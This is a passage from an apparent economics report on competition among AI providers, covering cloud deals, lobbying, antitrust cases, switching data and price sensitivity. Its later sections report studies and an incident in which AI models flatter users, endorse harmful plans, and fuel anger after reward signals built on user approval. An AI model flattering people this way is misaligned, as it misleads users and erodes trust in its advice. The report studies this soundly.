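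The sponsor has an interest in the conclusion, but the figures are still informative. The fall from 72% to 29% is hard to explain if customers have no real alternatives. However, the figure covers only one service, whose users have chosen a tool for mixing models and are probably readier to switch than a bank with a three-year contract. The 13 changes of leader could also have come from the same three companies repeatedly overtaking each other, which would be good for buyers of coding tools but wouldn't show that a fourth company could join those three.

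CCIA adds that start-ups earned about 63% of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. That is weak evidence of rivalry between model developers, because a start-up's legal assistant may run on Claude or GPT, in a data centre that Amazon or Microsoft owns.

Open-weight models address the worry about concentration better, because a customer can keep running one whatever its developer later decides. But someone still has to pay to train the next one. Corrigan warns that a dominant company may publish a model to draw other developers into its ecosystem, and Meta's decision to withhold the weights of Muse Spark shows that a company can also stop releasing them.

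The evidence that a few firms control the computing power is stronger than the evidence that they have used that control to keep developers from competing. Prices and product quality give little sign that developers are holding back. Developers' ties to these firms may matter more if computing power runs short, or if a developer can't meet its commitments and has to turn to its suppliers for help.

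### Rivals in politics

Providers also try to shape the laws they work under. In mandatory federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying the federal government, and Meta reported about $26 million. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, which for Meta includes much besides AI, and they leave out lobbying of state governments.

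Much larger sums went into elections, mostly through *super PACs*, groups that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation in place of differing state laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta was putting $65 million into political groups focused on state races.

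The two camps clashed over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. Leading the Future's network paid for advertisements against him, and a group linked to Public First paid for advertisements supporting him. One of the attacks concerned his former employer's work for the immigration authorities, so voters who saw it would have learned nothing about the disagreement over AI behind it.

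This division probably limited the companies' influence in some cases. Anthropic publicly endorsed California's bill on AI transparency in September 2025, while other technology companies and their trade groups lobbied against it. Legislators could then point to a leading developer that was willing to accept the rules, which made it harder to argue that they were unworkable. The bill became law that month, although it was milder than one the governor had vetoed a year earlier.

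The fight over a ten-year ban on state AI regulation is a less clear case. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws, while Anthropic's chief executive argued against the ban in the New York Times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. But state officials of both parties and child safety groups also campaigned against it, so it might well have failed even if every AI company had supported it.

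On other questions the providers want the same thing. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic asked the government to speed up the supply of power for data centres. They may be right that the country needs it, but people who would live beside the power lines could not count on either company to argue their side. Political funding is also uneven. Anthropic's $20 million was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised, and if the public relies on one wealthy company to oppose the others, that opposition lasts only as long as the company disagrees with them.

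### Competition cases over AI

The dispute over WhatsApp shows how a company can use one popular product to favour its AI. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its terms to bar general-purpose chatbots from the system businesses use to reach people there, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had been using ChatGPT through WhatsApp. Meta argued that it had built the system for customer service and that chatbots put a heavy load on it.

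Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December 2025, while it continued to investigate. The European Commission opened its own case that month and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose temporary measures too. Brazil's authority also opened an investigation. None of these steps was a final ruling that Meta had broken the law. In March 2026 Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for a year, for a fee, but a high enough fee can keep rivals out as effectively as a ban.

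In the United States, the government's case against Google has produced the most important order so far. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he barred exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini app, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

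xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that the deal to build ChatGPT into iPhones shut out other chatbots. The judge allowed the case to proceed, which required him to find only that the claims were plausible. Regulators have had less success with investments. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

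### What the remedies would change

Corrigan sets three goals for policy: more competition among computing providers, a more equal chance to develop models and applications, and open routes to customers. The proposals under each goal would work quite differently.

Governments could require cloud systems to work together and ban fees for leaving. A developer that could move cheaply from Amazon to Google could more easily refuse bad terms from either. The European Union has legislated for part of this in its Data Act, which bans switching charges from January 2027. But free transfers don't help a developer that has promised to spend $110 billion with one supplier. Governments could also require cloud firms to treat their customers alike, as utilities often must. That would address the fear that Google might serve Gemini first when computing capacity is short, although a regulator would need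 detailed knowledge of a data centre's workload to prove favouritism.

Limits on *tying*, or selling one thing only to customers who also take another, would apply to the investments. Amazon could still buy shares in a developer, but it couldn't require the developer to spend the money on Amazon's cloud. Smaller cloud companies could then compete for that business. But Amazon might invest less, and developers would have to find the money elsewhere.

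The most drastic proposal would force Amazon, Google and Microsoft to separate their cloud businesses from the rest of their operations. Each cloud company would then have no AI model of its own to favour, and Google's developers would have to pay for computing as Anthropic does. But separation would break up the arrangement that lets Google design chips and models together, and a newly independent cloud company could recreate the conflict of interest by buying shares in a developer.

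Merger control could deal with that, but existing rules don't suit these partnerships well. American law requires companies to notify the authorities before large purchases of voting shares, but Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Authorities could instead review any large investment that comes with a supply contract. They would need to act early, as the FTC's case against Meta shows. The FTC sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and lost in November 2025 after the judge found that Meta now faced strong competition from TikTok and YouTube.

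That delay is the main argument for setting rules in advance, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does for the largest platforms. CCIA's *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’* (2026) opposes extending the Act to generative AI and prefers ordinary competition law, which acts after the conduct has occurred. The WhatsApp case gives this position some support, since Italy's authority intervened about two months after Meta announced its terms. Temporary orders can be quick when the conduct is public and the victims complain. They are less suited to a default setting or ranking that slowly steers customers towards the owner's product, where a general ban on such favouritism would work better.

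Portable chat histories would help individual customers switch providers without starting again. Providers would have to export conversations, saved memories and preferences in a form that a rival's assistant could read. OECD analysts also link the expected economic gains from AI to users' ability to switch easily. European privacy law already gives people a right to take away data they have provided, but that right may not cover an assistant's own conclusions about a user, which could be what makes the assistant useful. Transfers would also carry private information about other people, and a fraudster who gained access to an account could take years of conversations in one file.

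Finally, a government could run its own cloud. Corrigan compares this to the US Postal Service, which gives people an alternative to FedEx and UPS. A public cloud could let universities and small companies train modest models, test the large providers' products, and turn down an investor's terms. But it would struggle to support a new competitor at the frontier, because a public budget of $1 billion would last less than three weeks at the rate Anthropic spent on developing models in early 2026.

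## Whether customers can and do change provider

The case for competition depends first on customers being able to change provider. The best evidence is about companies that buy models by the token, because the marketplace OpenRouter publishes data on what its customers use. OpenRouter offers programmers hundreds of models through one account, and they can switch models by changing a few characters of code. There is less evidence about people who chat with an assistant, and most of it is estimates of how many people use each app.

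### A thousandfold fall in price

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined OpenRouter's figures with records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Fradkin also works for Amazon. They tracked the lowest price at which customers could buy a given level of performance, measured by an index of eight benchmarks. The price of the cheapest model comparable to GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, fell by a factor of about a thousand in two years. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis give the same figure in a 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article that grew out of this work.

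Most customers have saved much less than that, because the figure is for the cheapest model at each level, not the models people usually buy. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) weighted OpenRouter prices by use and adjusted them for capability, speed and other features. On that measure, prices fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026, or about twelvefold over two years. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports an Andreessen Horowitz estimate that lies between the two, at roughly tenfold a year.

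The average price customers paid per token fell more slowly still, by 17% a year in Zhang and colleagues' data. Customers have used most of the saving to buy better models. During 2025, the median performance score of models used on OpenRouter, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44, while prices per token stayed fairly steady.

### What competition adds to cheaper computing

*LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes the 2026 article's three reasons for the fall in prices: developers have learned to get the same performance from smaller models, hardware and the software that runs models have improved, and companies compete. The first two reduce the cost of producing an answer. Competition affects how much of that saving reaches the customer and gives companies a reason to look for savings.

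The effect of switching on prices is easiest to see with open-weight models, because many companies can host the same one. In late 2025, 14 open models each had at least ten hosts. Weighted by use, open models' prices changed in about one week in ten, often downwards, while closed models' prices changed in about one week in a hundred. Most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale, even though they have probably become cheaper to run.

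Open models also cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Cheaper computing can't easily explain that gap, since both kinds of developer have access to it. But a closed model may cost more to run than an open one with the same score, or be better in ways that benchmarks miss, so some of the gap may not be profit that competition would remove.

Developers compete mainly by releasing new models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for its closest equivalent. Zhang and colleagues found that the posted prices of existing models barely changed in the following weeks, so customers who wanted to pay less had to switch models.

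Google and DeepSeek launched Gemini 2.5 Flash and V4 Flash at promotional prices, then raised them once many customers had adopted the models. Two cases don't establish a general practice, but they fit Xu and colleagues' prediction that a developer may charge little until its customers have invested in its model. Developers may have begun to compete more directly on price. PYMNTS reported in August 2026 that the three largest had all moved in that direction within weeks of each other.

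### New leaders and lost customers

The most popular models change quickly. The ten most used on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of all use, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model typically loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and keeps about 4% after a year.

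A model's share of use can fall while its customers stay, because the market is growing. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over the first year of a typical leading model. Among the leading models still on sale after a year, the median one had lost about 91% of its share of use, but its revenue was only 8% lower. Much of the change therefore came from customers giving new work to newer models. This still puts pressure on a provider whose spending commitments assume years of growth.

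It matters whether the new work goes to a rival or to the same company's next model, and the studies seem to disagree on this. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined the weeks around three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models showed no obvious change. Use of two Gemini models grew rapidly without visibly taking customers from anyone. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* concludes that demand for a new model rarely comes from other developers' users.

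Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, attribute about four-fifths of a leading model's lost share over a year to newer models from rivals. Timing explains part of the difference. They estimate that customers take five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a change in the available models, so a study of the first few weeks would miss much of the movement. Rivals can also gain share by winning new work, even if use of the older model doesn't fall.

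However, the four-fifths figure depends on the assumption that a new model takes business from all existing models in proportion to their popularity. When the researchers allowed models from the same developer to be closer substitutes, the share of the decline due to a company's own newer models rose from about a seventh to about a third, but rivals still accounted for most of the decline.

Customers also move faster for some kinds of work than for others. A leading model's share of programming use halves in nine weeks, but its share of role-play takes about seven months to halve, and its share of translation doesn't fall in the first year. Programmers may move sooner partly because they can test a model's code by running it. People who need a translation often can't check it, because they can't read one of the two languages.

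The number of good alternatives also varies. In 2025, OpenRouter use for programming, health and marketing was about as concentrated as a market split equally between two or three firms. The number of developers with models on OpenRouter roughly doubled that year, to 85. But only ten of them sold closed models, and that number had not changed since April.

### Most companies rely on one model

Azure's records show that the share of companies using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of these companies still gave more than 90% of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most were experimenting rather than dividing their work between models.

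That finding is more about the choice of model than the choice of provider. Almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a company that moved from one OpenAI model to another would count as using two models. A company that used one OpenAI model on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would count as using only one. The records could therefore overstate or understate how many companies use several providers.

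Fradkin found much more multihoming on OpenRouter. Users of two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also made heavy use of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models. However, these totals combine many people's choices, and they could look the same if each person used only one provider.

A company that relies mainly on one model may still be able to switch providers. Microsoft and Figma kept several providers and chose between them for particular features, and even doing a small amount of work with a second provider can keep switching possible. The records can't show how many companies have tested an alternative well enough to rely on it at short notice.

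### How much buyers respond to price

Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with the *price elasticity of demand*, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. It is normally negative because people buy less when the price rises, but economists often omit the minus sign. If a 10% price cut leads customers to buy 20% more, the elasticity is 2. A price cut increases the seller's revenue when the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it when the elasticity is below 1.

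Three studies using OpenRouter data produced very different figures. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest, based on a study of 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz.

| Study | What it compares | Extra use associated with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | The same open model at different hosts | About 11% |
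| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, after adjusting for capability, speed and developer | About 7% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, with no such adjustment | 0.5 to 0.7% |

The figures differ mainly because the studies compare different things. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, so a simple comparison of price and use hides much of the effect of price. If an excellent model at $3 and a mediocre one at $0.30 are equally popular, price appears not to matter, even though the excellent model might be far more popular if it also cost $0.30. Aubakirova and colleagues' figure therefore describes a pattern across the market and does not predict what would happen if one provider cut its prices.

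Demirer and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing hosts of the same model. A 10% lower price went with only 5.5% more use when they ignored which model each host offered, and with roughly twice that increase when they compared hosts of the same model. But this comparison measures how readily customers change host, which should be easier than changing model. It may also overstate customers' own sensitivity to price, because OpenRouter's software can choose the host automatically and takes price into account.

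Zhang and colleagues' elasticity estimate of 0.7 is probably too low. It implies that a provider could raise its price by 10%, lose about 7% of its use, and earn more revenue from less computing. Providers would then have little reason to leave prices where they are, unless they were deliberately undercharging to win customers. Zhang and colleagues accept that expensive models may have advantages their data does not capture, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

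Even the highest of the three estimates is modest. It implies that a host charging 10% less for an identical model gains only about 11% more use, rather than taking most of its rivals' business. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some customers may not check prices often.

Capability has a much larger effect than price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability, a typical difference between two models on sale, multiplies a model's share of use by about 15. The threat of losing customers therefore gives a provider a strong reason to keep its models among the best and a weaker one to keep them cheap.

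### The move to open-weight models

Open models' lower prices did not make them dominant for most of 2025. Their share on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, partly because xAI released a popular closed model for programming. The market then changed quickly. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

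| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four developers (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Use of the four developers' closed models almost tripled in the first half of 2026, but other models accounted for about five-sixths of the growth in traffic. Most of that growth probably went to open models, though the figure also includes closed models from smaller developers.

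Some customers switched providers entirely. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

The table shows shares of tokens, not of spending. In mid-2025 closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens on OpenRouter and open ones $0.23, according to a study that Taboga cites. At those prices, closed models with 23% of the tokens would still receive about 70% of the spending. A provider can therefore lose a lot of traffic while keeping most of the higher-paid work.

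OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch. Many are small software companies and programmers who chose the service because it makes changing models easy, and about half of its classified traffic is programming. Large companies with negotiated contracts mostly buy elsewhere, and people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly don't appear in the data. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have built and tested their own systems around a model to switch more slowly.

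Some customers have good reasons to pay more for a closed model. Banks, hospitals and law firms often need a supplier that will promise to protect their data and accept legal liability. A file of model parameters does not come with such a promise. Many companies also worry that Chinese laws could require a provider to hand over data. A customer can avoid sending data to China by running the model on its own computers, but that requires hardware and staff.

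Customers also cannot switch to a provider that lacks the capacity to serve them. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity within days, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. Other companies can host an open-weight model, but they also need enough chips.

### How consumers divide their time

Sensor Tower (2026), a market research company, estimates how many people use each assistant through its app or website. ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in March 2026. The end-of-May shares below come from Tech Digest, and the user numbers come from The American Bazaar.

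| | Share of users | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | More than 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 662 million |
| Claude | 10.3% | 245 million |

Every other assistant had less than 5%. Someone who uses two assistants probably counts twice in these figures, so ChatGPT could lose share without losing users. If ten people use only ChatGPT and six of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 62.5%, even though all ten still use it. ChatGPT was still gaining users in 2026, so at least some of its decline in share came from people who added a second assistant or were new to AI and chose a rival.

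Other figures suggest that people do abandon assistants. The research company Apptopia (2026) estimates that Perplexity's share of American use peaked at about 6% in October 2025 and had fallen below 2% by March 2026. Claude's American share more than tripled, according to Sensor Tower, and some of its new users had left ChatGPT over OpenAI's military contract.

The results also depend on what researchers count. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Grok had 15.2% of the market for chatbot apps, up from 1.6% a year earlier, but Sensor Tower's wider count in May put it below 5%. The market is more concentrated by time spent than by number of users. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Many people may have tried another assistant without using it much.

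### What keeps people with an assistant

An assistant becomes more useful as it gathers information about its user. After a year, this may include their job, which medicines they take and how they like their emails written. A new assistant starts without this information. Taboga counts this history among the main switching costs and writes that it is hard to move between providers, but he does not measure how much it matters.

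ChatGPT lets people download their conversations, but the download doesn't by itself give them another assistant that can use those conversations. The telephone market offers some evidence of what could happen if moving were easier. Until May 1993, an American business had to give up its toll-free number if it changed supplier. The economist Brian Viard found that as that date approached, AT&T reduced its profit margins on contracts that included toll-free numbers, compared with those that didn't. Letting customers keep their numbers when they switch can therefore help even those who stay. The comparison with AI is limited because a phone number works equally well with any supplier, while one assistant's notes about a user may be of little use to another.

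Defaults matter because many people use whatever is already on their phone. In late 2025, twice as many Americans with Android phones reached Gemini through features built into the phone as through its own app, according to a Tech Digest report. Google owns both Android and Gemini, so a rival has to persuade people to install something else. But defaults were not the only reason for Gemini's success. Its active users grew by 30% between August and November that year, and the same report attributes most of that growth to a popular new image generator.

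Bundling also makes it harder to change provider. Along with a model, a coding assistant or office subscription may include search, connections to other software, technical support and a contract that covers security. A rival's model could be just as good and still be a poor replacement for the whole package.

Habit is harder to observe. Someone who opens the same assistant several times a day may never compare it with another, even if both are free.

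Businesses face the additional cost of adapting their software. A company may have connected Claude Code or Codex to its own systems, set permissions for what the tool can change, and written instructions and tests that suit one model's behaviour. It has to check all of this before it can safely switch to another tool. Suppose the work costs $20,000 and a rival would be 10% cheaper. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI would recover the cost in about ten weeks, but one that spends $20,000 a year would take ten years to recover it.

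However, customers who stay with a provider are not necessarily trapped. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet charged $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro charged $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude remained more popular on OpenRouter, where users can easily change models. Fradkin suggests that programmers may have valued qualities the benchmark didn't measure, that Claude may have worked better with their tools, or that the brand may have mattered. MIT FutureTech adds that testing a new model can be expensive.

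Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the same model in the fifth month, a much larger share than in later groups. The researchers think these models were the first to do a particular job well enough, so customers built their systems around them. Some people who had stopped using DeepSeek's models later came back, which suggests that they had compared the alternatives and preferred DeepSeek.

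Customers who can easily switch providers may protect those who can't. When a provider charges everyone the same posted price, it has to keep that price low enough to retain large buyers who could easily leave, and small buyers benefit too. This protection weakens when large customers negotiate private discounts, as many of Anthropic's do, because the provider can then keep them without offering everyone else a better deal.

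## Whether users reward the AI that serves them best

Making it easy to switch AI providers improves the market only if users switch to something better. The second premise of the case for competition is that they do. Sycophancy is a hard test of that premise because users enjoy flattery immediately, but the harm from bad advice comes later, and they may never trace it back to the AI.

### What flattery does to judgment

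In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 widely used models side with their users. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. The researchers also gave the models statements about harmful plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and 47% of the replies that clearly took a side endorsed the plan.

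They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove of the participant's conduct.

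People who received support were more convinced they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

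Participants still preferred the flattering AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more. In the real conflicts and in one of the imagined-dispute experiments, they said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

Many people who talked to a flattering AI called it "objective" or "fair", about as often as people who talked to a critical one, according to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. This suggests they didn't knowingly choose comfort over honesty. If people can't tell flattery from a fair assessment, they may reward flattery while sincerely looking for good advice.

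The 13% figure reflects what people said they would do minutes after a single exchange, and it doesn't show how many would actually come back. It also depends on the comparison with a critical chatbot, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever had happened. Someone who would rather not return to that chatbot may still welcome honest advice. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who came away feeling justified may have been right. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined disputes, where many readers had already judged the conduct to be wrong.

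### An AI that agrees with people and still informs them

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and supporting a public policy. In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent doubled but had a 10% chance of being lost.

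Participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or a lot. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The baseline chatbot was designed to resemble ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their baseline chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's choices typically vary.) That was about a fifth of the gap without AI, which was about 1.03 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed (82%) had expected the groups to end up further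 apart, as they should if flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour.

Participants probably learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. A writer whose friend praises every draft can still learn from which drafts get the faintest praise. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did, perhaps because they knew how much flattery to expect. There is no correct amount to give a stranger, so moving closer together isn't an improvement in itself. But in the tasks that did have a correct answer, the baseline chatbot made participants' answers more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

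Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced the benefit. The share of its arguments that supported the participant's leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and it gave the correct answer less often. The two groups ended up about as far apart as people who had no AI.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same one again. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect. The table shows how the ratings changed with more flattery and with a newer model.

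| | More sycophantic instructions | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

These results slightly support the defenders of competition. Participants liked the more flattering version only a little less, but the 1.5-point fall in demand could plausibly be due to chance. The extra flattery wiped out most of the chatbot's effect on people's decisions but drove away hardly any customers. The newer model raised demand almost four times as much as the extra flattery reduced it, so a provider has much more reason to build a better model than to make its current one franker.

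Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the main consumer assistants in September 2026. They found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024, which counts against the idea that competition is making models steadily more sycophantic. However, all 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and Collina and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that competition will remove a bias every provider shares. The comparison used only each model's first reply to a decision task, so it could have missed changes in how assistants behave in long personal conversations.

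### How both findings can hold

The two experiments compared different levels of flattery, and commercial assistants fall roughly where the two ranges meet.

| | Less flattering AI | More flattering AI | Which one participants preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Always disapproves | About as approving as commercial models | More flattering |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | About as sycophantic as commercial models | More sycophantic than any of the 102 models | Less flattering, by a small margin |

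If people want some validation but not an unlimited amount, that could explain both the lack of a trend and why all 102 models lean the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already be close to the level users like best. If so, a provider would lose customers by flattering much more or much less than its rivals, and competition would keep them all near the same level.

Neither experiment tested an assistant only somewhat franker than ChatGPT, which is probably what a provider competing on honesty would sell. Users might like it just as much as the current ChatGPT. The evidence shows only that they prefer ChatGPT's current level of praise to constant disapproval and, slightly, to even more praise.

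The subject of the conversation may matter too. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral decisions and others, but the moral decisions they studied were mostly about sharing small sums of money. People probably want reassurance more after a quarrel with their sister than when dividing a small sum. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery could have stronger effects where someone's identity is at stake.

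The participants also had no history with the AI, whereas a regular user's assistant may have stored a great deal about them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models on claims they should have corrected or at least questioned. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when the researchers placed a profile of the user just before the question. The personal history that makes an assistant hard to leave may therefore also make it more sycophantic.

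### GPT-4o, withdrawn and then missed

OpenAI has described how users' approval led it to release a model that flattered too much. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In the final stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. El and Zou's models, which learned from an audience's choices, also picked up some bad habits that nobody had asked for.

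OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

Besides praising people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and thanked the people who had spoken up.

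Complaints probably did more here than cancellations ("voice" rather than "exit", in Hirschman's terms), because few people could have cancelled a subscription over one weekend. Complaints work best when the flattery is conspicuous, and this update flattered users so heavily that they noticed within hours. A model only slightly more flattering than the previous one could have passed the same tests, pleased the same users and stayed in place. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users rated it well.

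On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. The following week, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

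These users wanted the version that OpenAI had restored in April, not the one it had withdrawn, and some of them missed its writing style or had built their work around it, so they were not simply demanding flattery. They also may not have been typical. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But by then only paying customers could choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. A company that depends on renewals has good reason to listen to a group like that, particularly when its members are paying.

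Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found mixed attitudes to sycophancy among people who discussed ChatGPT on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some complained that it praised everything. One user proposed deliberately weak start-up ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked Claude or Gemini the same question and received criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. But some people who were isolated, or living with trauma or mental illness, wanted an AI that would affirm them, and felt that it helped.

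The case for competition depends on users comparing assistants, as these users did. Using more than one assistant showed them a fault they might otherwise have missed. But a comparison reveals only the differences between assistants. It also takes effort, and a person who has just received good news about their business plan has little reason to seek a second opinion.

### Votes as a substitute for each user's own judgment

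A user who can't test every assistant could rely on a public ranking. The best known comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where anyone can type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Because the models are anonymous, a famous name gives no advantage.

Arena can't simply rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model the score that best explains all the votes. If model A leads model B by d points, the chance that A wins a vote (ignoring ties) is

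1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If A is rated 100 points above B, A should beat B about 64% of the time. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the method predicts that A will beat C, even if the two have never been compared directly.

A score of this kind measures which answer visitors prefer shortly after reading it, so it can reflect how much they like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed 12,759 votes from the site in which the user had made a claim. The winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable.

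Part of that gap is harmless, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. The gap was 14.2 points when the user had made a correct factual claim. But it was largest, at 23.4 points, when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship. Cheng and colleagues found harm in similar situations.

People don't always vote this way. The same researchers also examined Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, in which people in five countries chose among four answers. On invalid moral and personal claims, these voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points. The two datasets differ in their questions as well as their voters, so we can't be sure what caused the contrast, but it suggests that a preference for flattery depends partly on whom researchers ask and how.

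### How providers tune for the ranking

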